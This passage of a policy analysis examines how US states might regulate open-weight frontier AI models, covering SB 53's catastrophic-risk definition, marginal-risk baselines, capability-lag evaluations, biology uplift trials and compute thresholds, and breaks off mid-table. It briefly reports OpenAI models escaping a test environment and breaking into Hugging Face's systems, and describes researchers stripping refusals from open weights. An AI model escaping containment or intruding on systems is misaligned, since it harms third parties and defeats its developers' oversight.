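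A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience of looking behind such arrangements, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They have more trouble answering the objection that a smaller company could produce a dangerous model. The California working group also raised this problem, citing DeepSeek, and advised against thresholds based on general company features such as number of employees. A threshold based on AI spending avoids covering a large firm that is only experimenting with AI, but it can still miss a small developer with a powerful model.

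Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They maintain that regulating the leading companies will still be necessary because those companies will pose distinctive risks even if dangerous capabilities spread. That is probably true, but the gap matters more for open releases than for hosted models, because a small company's published weights can spread as widely as Meta's, whereas its servers limit how many people can use a model it hosts.

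### Private standards bodies under government supervision

Ball has separately proposed having private organizations do much of the regulatory work. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains, the federal government would license these organizations to set standards, and several could compete. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A state could also license such organizations, and California's SB 813 is built around a similar idea, independent verification organizations.

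Lawfare describes a stricter design, the self-regulatory organization, which the executive branch is considering. The organization's rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. It would enforce them itself, and a company could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

An open developer has more to gain than most from protection against misuse lawsuits, because it has no control over its users. Its eligibility would depend on the standards. If a private body required continuous monitoring, no open-weight model could qualify, and its developer would still face lawsuits that developers of hosted models avoided. In a compulsory system, the same requirement would effectively ban open-weight models. Drafters should also avoid limiting the protection to misuse by "customers", since a person who downloads free weights may not legally be a customer.

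Critics expect that industry will capture such a body or that the body will produce stifling rules. Competing bodies might also attract members by offering easy standards. Ball's answer is government licensing, and Lawfare argues that carefully designing the organization's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency can check both dangers. Companies with hosted models could still use their influence to write standards that only they can meet. A legislature could reduce that risk by reserving seats for open developers, as SB 1047 would have done on its Board of Frontier Models, and by requiring a route to certification that does not depend on the developer controlling the model after release.

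### Waiting for evidence, or requiring it from the government

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, studied open weights at the Biden administration's request. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the federal government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to some weights. Developers could keep releasing models in the meantime. Many commenters on the California working group's draft recommended the NTIA report as a starting point for policy on openness.

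The danger is that the evidence will arrive after an irreversible release. The California report quotes an international panel of scientists on this "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared. The working group answers that evidence can come before a disaster, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. Tests of hosted models can also show officials what open models may soon be able to do, provided that open models stay some way behind. That warning period may be short. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rattled Silicon Valley in July by approaching the performance of leading American models.

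A state would find this approach hard to run alone. The NTIA wrote for a federal government that has intelligence agencies and national laboratories, while some commenters on the California draft doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI. The working group suggested that states could draw on federal testing institutions. A state that adopts the approach should also write down which findings would lead to which restrictions. Otherwise officials could monitor indefinitely, and a developer planning a release could not tell what might stop it.

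Montana's Right to Compute Act allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the law, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it in April 2025. It also requires a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Open developers can cite the law against future restrictions, though a court might have to decide whether publishing weights counts as using a computing resource.

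Opponents can fairly say that the act does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe caused by a model. A later legislature could repeal it, and it gives a Montana developer no protection from the laws of California or New York. Supporters can reply that preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, so the state keeps its power over serious dangers and must justify only its other restrictions. The act is hardest to apply to a danger that experts expect but nobody has yet seen, because a court would have to decide what makes a precaution "demonstrably necessary".

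### The open-weight letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the argument over open release moved to Washington. According to ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases based on criteria it had not specified, and officials were debating how to respond to the Chinese models. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

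Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and others published a letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies at its launch. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although both mostly sell access to closed models. a16z also signed. By August 3 the total had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter.

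The signers ask policymakers to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and want targeted rules against unlawful copying rather than broad limits on the technique. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect.

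OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines. The incident shows that open weights can help a defender in an emergency, but not that they help defenders more than attackers overall.

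Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a federal ban or limit. The signers mention no state law and do not explain what would make a restriction premature. A state legislator therefore cannot tell from the letter whether they would object to disclosure duties, which leave a developer free to publish.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen some competition, but rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn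 a virus into a weapon, but producing and distributing a defense would take years at best.

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities. This goes well beyond the disclosure framework that Anthropic proposed a year earlier. An open developer could submit its model for testing as easily as anyone else, but Amodei does not specify what should happen if the model fails. Only a developer that hosts its model could respond to a failure by adding monitoring. He also accepts that testing would need to be global to be effective, and no state has the power to require that.

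Some critics attributed Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter to its business interests. The Next Web quotes one who said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". The suspicion is reasonable, but the signers have interests too. Nvidia, for example, benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips. A signature is also weak evidence of a company's views, since OpenAI was warning officials about powerful open models in the same week that it signed.

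### How the approaches compare

A state can combine several of these approaches. Disclosure is the easiest to reconcile with open release and the only one that California has already begun to administer for frontier developers. But it cannot stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model if the developer describes the danger honestly. A legislature that wants to prevent dangerous releases needs a rule that applies before publication, such as a testing requirement with a stated consequence for failure. A legislature that thinks no state should burden open release will prefer to punish misuse or regulate deployment, though neither is likely to stop a determined attacker who has a private copy of the model.

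| Approach | Does it act before a catastrophe? | Can an open developer comply? | Can a state administer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure first | Indirectly, by exposing poor safety practices | Yes, except for reports on private use | Yes, and California already does |
| Punishing harmful uses | Only through deterrence | Yes, with no new duties | Yes, through existing prosecutors and agencies |
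| Regulating deployment only | Partly, but it misses private copies | Yes, since whoever runs the model has the duties | Yes for known businesses, but hardly for private users |
| Regulating the company | It can, depending on the duties, but it misses smaller developers | Yes, unless the duties require control after release | Yes, if officials can check AI spending |
| Private standards bodies | Yes, if the standards are demanding | Only if the standards do not require monitoring | Yes, with enough expertise to supervise them |
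| Monitoring first | Only if the evidence arrives before the release | Yes, until officials impose a restriction | With difficulty, unless federal testers help |
| Right to compute | Hardly, apart from the infrastructure rule | Yes, with no new duties for publishing weights | Yes, through the courts |
| Mandatory testing before release | Yes, if failure has consequences | Yes, if the model is safe enough without monitoring | Partly, since it needs expert testers and cannot control foreign releases |

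## Defining the harm and measuring what open release adds

Under any approach, state drafters have to specify the harms they want to prevent and choose what to compare a new model with. The comparison matters because developers that plan to publish weights will often argue that attackers could do just as well with models already online. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both points, and the comparison it uses leaves less room for that argument than a quick reading suggests.

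### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. The developer's work includes deployment, which the act defines broadly enough to cover publishing weights. The disaster must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

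- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition determines which dangers a large developer's framework must address and which harms the developer must later report as critical safety incidents, but it does not prohibit any release.

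The casualty threshold appears to count deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet it. The act does not define "serious injury." Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data and stolen funds could count toward the $1 billion, though a company's lost sales might not.

The single-incident rule matters more for open release than the size of the floors. Suppose a criminal gang used copies of an open-weight model to steal $5 million from each of 300 companies. The total would be $1.5 billion, but a court would probably see 300 incidents, each far below the floor. If one self-spreading program did the same damage, a court might well call it a single incident, a term the act does not define. The rule therefore excludes harm that many people cause separately, which open release could easily increase. Without the rule, though, unrelated frauds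 by many users could together push a popular model past the floor, and its developer's exposure would grow with every download.

The cyberattack clause also leaves out attacks that a person directs. A skilled criminal who guides a model step by step is exercising human oversight, so the clause does not cover the attack, however much the model helped. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. Some of those operations will run without supervision, but many may not. To cover the supervised ones, a legislature would have to drop the oversight condition for cyberattacks.

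The control clause is unclear when applied to openly released models. A copy running on a stranger's computer is outside its developer's control, but it has not evaded that control, because the developer gave it up. Drafters could clarify the clause by referring to the control of whoever operates the model.

The California Legislature used a different list for "critical harm", the equivalent term in SB 1047.

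| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Property | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | More than $1 billion |
| Events | Could be a series of cyberattacks | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, including attacks by people following a model's precise instructions | On any target, but only without meaningful human oversight |
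| Other crimes by a model | With "limited" human oversight | With no meaningful human oversight |
| Unlisted harms | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | None |

The last row is the most important for an open developer. If someone used a model's advice to crash a financial market, SB 53 would not cover the event, because no weapon is involved and a human is in charge. Under SB 1047, a court might have found it a grave harm to public safety and security. An open-ended clause protects the public against dangers that legislators failed to foresee. But a developer can't test for a harm that nobody has named, and an open developer can't add a safeguard to copies already released when the harm becomes apparent. The clause was especially burdensome in SB 1047 because that bill prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk. In a disclosure law, it would mainly give developers more to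 write. A state that intends to block releases could keep a closed list of harms and let an agency propose additions, which would apply only to later models.

SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This third exclusion determines whether a developer can cite its competitors' models to show that information is already available.

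### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, compared with what people could already do without it. Suppose that an attacker with existing tools has a 2% chance of success and that a new model raises it to 3%. Over 100 attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from two to three. If the model also led more people to try, raising the number of attempts to 150, the expected number of successes would be 4.5. A full estimate has to include both the additional attempts and the higher chance of success.

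The size of the increase depends on which existing tools count. Suppose an attacker would have a 1% chance of success using search engines, textbooks and other sources without AI, a 2% chance with earlier open models as well, and a 3% chance with the new model. If earlier open models count as existing tools, the new model adds one point. SB 53 does not ask for percentages, but its exclusion does not cover information available only from other AI models, so the effect is the same as measuring from 1%, and the new model adds two points. The gap between the two methods widens with each release.

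| Release | Attacker's chance of success afterward | Points added to everything already public | Points added to sources other than AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | – |
| First | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3% | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 4% | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 5% | 1 | 4 |

The middle column is the reason to support SB 53's baseline. All four developers could honestly report a small marginal risk, although the attacker's chance of success had risen fivefold. Wallace and colleagues, who work for a company that has published open weights, similarly advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release adds much risk.

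The objection is that the last column exaggerates the effect of each developer's decision. If the fourth developer withheld its model, the attacker would use the third, and the chance of success would be 4%, not 1%. The column also counts the same danger repeatedly, so its entries add up to ten percentage points even though the four releases together added only four.

A disclosure law can require both figures, since one describes how dangerous models have become and the other describes what withholding this model would achieve, but a law that blocks releases has to choose between them. With SB 53's baseline, a state could block an American model when a near copy was already available from China. If everything public counted as an existing tool, the state could never stop a series of releases that each added a little risk. As a compromise, drafters could require each new model to be compared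 with those that were public a year earlier. If all four releases in the table came out within a year, the fourth would count for four points. The state might still block a model whose equal was already online, but only until that equal had been public for a year.

SB 1047's baseline of public information allowed more AI output than SB 53's does. SB 1047 excluded only information from covered models and their derivatives, so an answer from a smaller model could count as public. SB 53 excludes information from every foundation model, a term that covers general-purpose models of any size. Neither text addresses model answers that someone posts on a website. On a literal reading, the website is a source other than a model, so a determined developer could argue that the post made the information public.

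SB 53's exclusion also applies only to information. If a model carries out a cyberattack itself, the developer can't use the exclusion and would have to argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to harm that another model would have made possible anyway. The act does not define that phrase, so a court might accept the argument, or it might conclude that the legislature addressed alternative sources in the exclusion and chose not to count other models.

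### How far open models are behind

Researchers have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones. This lag is a rough guide to how soon an ability that companies now restrict with filters and account checks may be available without those safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task. AISI also used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science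 and software as well as hacking.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The 2026 lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model to score higher. Epoch has since published a separate estimate for hacking, in *Open-weight models*.

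| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, overall ability, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

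UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It gives less weight to its network results because they come from fewer tests. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. It warns that the result does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

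Other evidence suggests that the true gap is wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results show a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public software benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on one that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Epoch notes that open developers may optimize harder for public tests and that leading companies do not always release their best models. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch test models in simple standard setups, not the coding tools in which developers train them, so the scores may not match what people achieve in practice.

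A single test score can also overstate a model's ability. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's broader cyber index put it 6 to 7 months behind. Legislators can reasonably use a lag of roughly four to seven months as a working figure for hacking. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, and UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

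### What the Chinese models can do

The two governments also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected networks.

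Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The testers gave it 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and it never took full control of the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Those models ran without their usual external filters, which members of the public can't switch off. The comparison therefore shows the models' capabilities, but understates the advantage an attacker gains by using a private copy of Kimi K3 instead of an ordinary account with a hosted service.

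The built-in safeguards of both Chinese models did little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers are. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone running the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

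There is some evidence of misuse outside the laboratory. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. To calculate the marginal risk in either case, an investigator would also have to know whether attackers could have done the same with a hosted model, an older open model or their own skills.

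### Experiments on biological risk

Two studies come closer to measuring marginal risk directly, and they use different baselines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from the summer of 2025 that compared people who had AI models with people who could use anything on the internet except AI models. The second group's access is close to SB 53's baseline. OpenAI compared its own open-weight model with other models, including open ones that were already public.

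Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to the two groups. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

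Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

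These results are evidence against the largest claims about what AI did for beginners in 2025. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and they warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial can't show that today's open-weight models are harmless, because the models it tested are now old. On CAISI's overall measure, GLM-5.2 matches a hosted model from December 2025, several months after the trial ended. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, but high test scores don't prove that models are dangerous, since the trial suggests that beginners may struggle to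 turn such ability into results.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues made versions that no longer refused requests and trained them further in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

Even after this training, the biology version scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. On hacking, the model scored below o3 and failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. The team judged the marginal risk small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*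 (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field.

The study is a useful precedent because it tested what others could turn the model into, whereas many developers had tested only the version they published. But OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers also did not give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated the capabilities already available, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools.

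### Whether safeguards can survive modification

The disagreement over open release would be much smaller if developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove. But refusals can be removed. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general ability.

Removing dangerous material from the training data looks more promising, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several of the biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained on the full amount. Lighter filtering may be too weak, or the model may have inferred information missing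 from its training data. OpenAI's researchers expect developers to need new methods if models keep improving at the same pace. Filtering also does less to prevent hacking, because the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

### Evidence of benefits

Evidence of benefits comes mostly from individual cases. The best known is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hosted models refused to analyze the attack logs, so the company turned to open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies the model it used as GLM-5.2, which CAISI found would write exploits. Complying with requests that other models refuse made GLM-5.2 risky, but also useful to a company under attack. Cisco has since released open-weight models, called Antares, that search code for vulnerabilities.

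Low prices help both defenders and attackers. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost an estimated $0.28, against $12.50 for another Anthropic model. At those prices, a town or small hospital could afford to check its own systems, as could a criminal who wanted to attack them.

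The research benefits are easier to observe. UK AISI has a team whose safety work requires access to weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it could run any test without going through Z.ai. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests.

Researchers have measured how well open models attack simulated networks, but the studies above do not measure how many attacks open models prevent, so they give legislators no figure to weigh against the risks. This gap in the evidence does not show that the benefits are small.

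### Whether a law should prevent some releases

In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that SB 1047 might stop some releases and thought those releases should be stopped. The argument for this view is that some models are acceptable as hosted services, because filters and account checks prevent most misuse, but unacceptable as downloads. If the possible harm is mass death and the evidence is uncertain, it is better to risk waiting too long, because a developer can still publish later but can never take back published weights. UK AISI does not call for a ban, but it accepts much of this reasoning when it writes that publishing a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

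Opponents reply that waiting also does harm, because researchers and defenders go without a useful tool. If another developer publishes a similar model, the restriction achieves only a delay. The NTIA's advice to gather evidence before restricting anything reflects the same concern. If a state blocked an American model as strong as the best hosted ones, a foreign equivalent might be online in four to seven months at the current lag.

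A few months' delay can still be valuable, depending on the danger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, emphasizes UK AISI's point that defenders have a short time to prepare. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells hosted models, but the point does not depend on who makes it. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within weeks, so several months' warning could prevent real damage. Biological defenses take much longer. If Amodei is right that producing and distributing one would take years, a delay of several months would accomplish little, and only a restriction that foreign developers also observed would protect anyone. A state acting alone can therefore do least about biological threats, which most worry supporters of prevention.

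People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from equal access. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Epoch's Firefox experiment supports him in one respect, since the exploits worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers. But that delay is partly due to how Firefox distributes its fixes, and its makers could shorten it whether or not anyone releases another model.

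The argument that a release adds little risk because comparable models are already public is strong for a model that trails the best open models. It does not apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, which would add a great deal of risk by any baseline. Deciding when a model has reached that level is harder, and one may have already. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system from July 2025, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. GLM-5.2, an open model, matches a later OpenAI model in overall ability, though this does not prove that it is equally good at biology. CAISI's published assessment does not settle the question because it did not test the accuracy of the model's answers to sensitive biology questions.

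## Setting the threshold for which developers and models are covered

Legislators cannot sensibly require every developer of an AI model to assess the risk of mass casualties, so a frontier law needs a test for which developers and models it covers. SB 53 uses training compute to identify the models and annual revenue to identify the companies with the heaviest duties, and New York adopted the same approach. The test can matter more to open developers than the duties themselves, because a developer that falls outside it has no duties under the law. Several of the best-known open-weight models have fallen outside it.

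### The tests a drafter can use

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares thresholds by when a developer can know the result, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Timing matters most for open release because a developer cannot take back published weights. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It can measure a model's capabilities only after training, but before it publishes the weights. The number of users, which the European Union uses to identify very large online platforms, is known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn it.

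That leaves six realistic candidates for a state law.

| Test | Catches | Misses | Cost to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models from very large training runs, whoever trains them | Efficient models that do as much with less computing | Low for the developer, higher for an outsider |
| Training cost | Expensive models | Cheap models, and more of them as prices fall | Moderate, because developers keep their accounts differently |
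| Company revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Nonprofits, and startups with few sales | Very low |
| Research spending | Well-funded laboratories, even before they sell anything | Small laboratories | Moderate, because accounts must separate AI from other work |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Dangers that the tests fail to reveal | High, because it needs tests that people trust |
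| Designation by an official | Unusual models that a fixed rule would miss | Models that officials overlook or reach too late | High, because it needs expert staff |

Although revenue gives a good indication of whether a developer can pay for lawyers, it is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. Anthropic's proposed framework addressed this with an alternative test based on research or capital spending.

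Training cost is more directly tied to the model, but falling prices weaken a fixed dollar threshold and would have weakened SB 1047's. The working group also considered training costs hard to compare between developers. One company may rent chips at the market price while another uses chips it bought three years ago.

Capability is the closest of the six to what legislators care about. A state could cover any model that scored above a set level at finding software flaws, much as federal law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. But laboratories agree on how to measure lead, while researchers still disagree about which AI evaluations are reliable. Developers would also have a reason to test halfheartedly if a high score brought new duties.

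Outsiders can check some of these quantities more easily when a model is open, because anyone can download the weights, count the parameters and run capability tests. But the amount of training data stays private unless the developer publishes it. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them, as the working group saw in earlier AI policy in New York. A law that works this way can fail because so many companies decide they are exempt.

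### Estimating training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate of the computing used to train a language model:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. The computer uses two to multiply the parameter by a number and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

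Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision. The figure is 38% of SB 53's threshold, so Llama 3.1 would not count as a frontier model under that law.

Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the network into parts and activates only a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters count toward N, so a very large model can need relatively little computing to train. DeepSeek-V3, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

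The formula also works in reverse. A model with 49 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on this many tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14

That is about 340 trillion tokens, almost 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens used | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | Trillions, with no exact figure | About 3,300 trillion |
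| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | About 450 trillion |
| Hypothetical model | 49 billion | – | About 340 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | About 41 trillion |

An outsider could get the active parameter counts of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, from the published files, but would need the developers' own counts of training tokens to estimate where each model falls relative to the threshold. The table offers a rough check. A model's original training run will fall below the threshold unless the model activates well over 100 billion parameters or its developer has many times more data than Meta had.

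The California Legislature counts the original run toward the legal total, along with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer applies. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Developers use it heavily for models that reason step by step. It takes more computing per token than ordinary training because the model must first generate each attempt, at about 2N operations per token, and then be trained on it, at about 6N.

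Suppose the developer of the 49-billion-parameter model had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to use another 8.8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which is more than seven times the original run and corresponds to about 225 trillion tokens of attempts. A developer could do this, and outsiders might not find out, because SB 53 does not require the transparency report to include a compute figure.

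The act does not specify whether a model's computing total includes abandoned training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. It also doesn't mention distillation, in which a new model is trained on an older model's outputs. The computing used to train the older model probably doesn't count toward the new model's total, so a distilled model can stay below the threshold while benefiting from a much larger training run. A legislature could count the older model's computing as well, but few developers would know the figure if the older model belonged to another company.

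When a developer publishes neither N nor D, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware used. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of their maximum speed for 30 days, will perform about 10^26 operations. Data center operators know how many chips a customer used and for how long, so a regulator could ask them to confirm a developer's claim.

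### SB 53's two tiers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute, regardless of the developer's size. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that most of the law's requirements depend on both the compute and revenue tests, which is more accurate than CSIS's description of the law as covering only companies that pass both.

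A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But its transparency report needs only basic details, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and does not have to summarize the developer's risk assessments. The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The table sorts some open developers by the tier they would enter if they trained a model above the threshold.

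| Open developer | Revenue in the previous year | Tier above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
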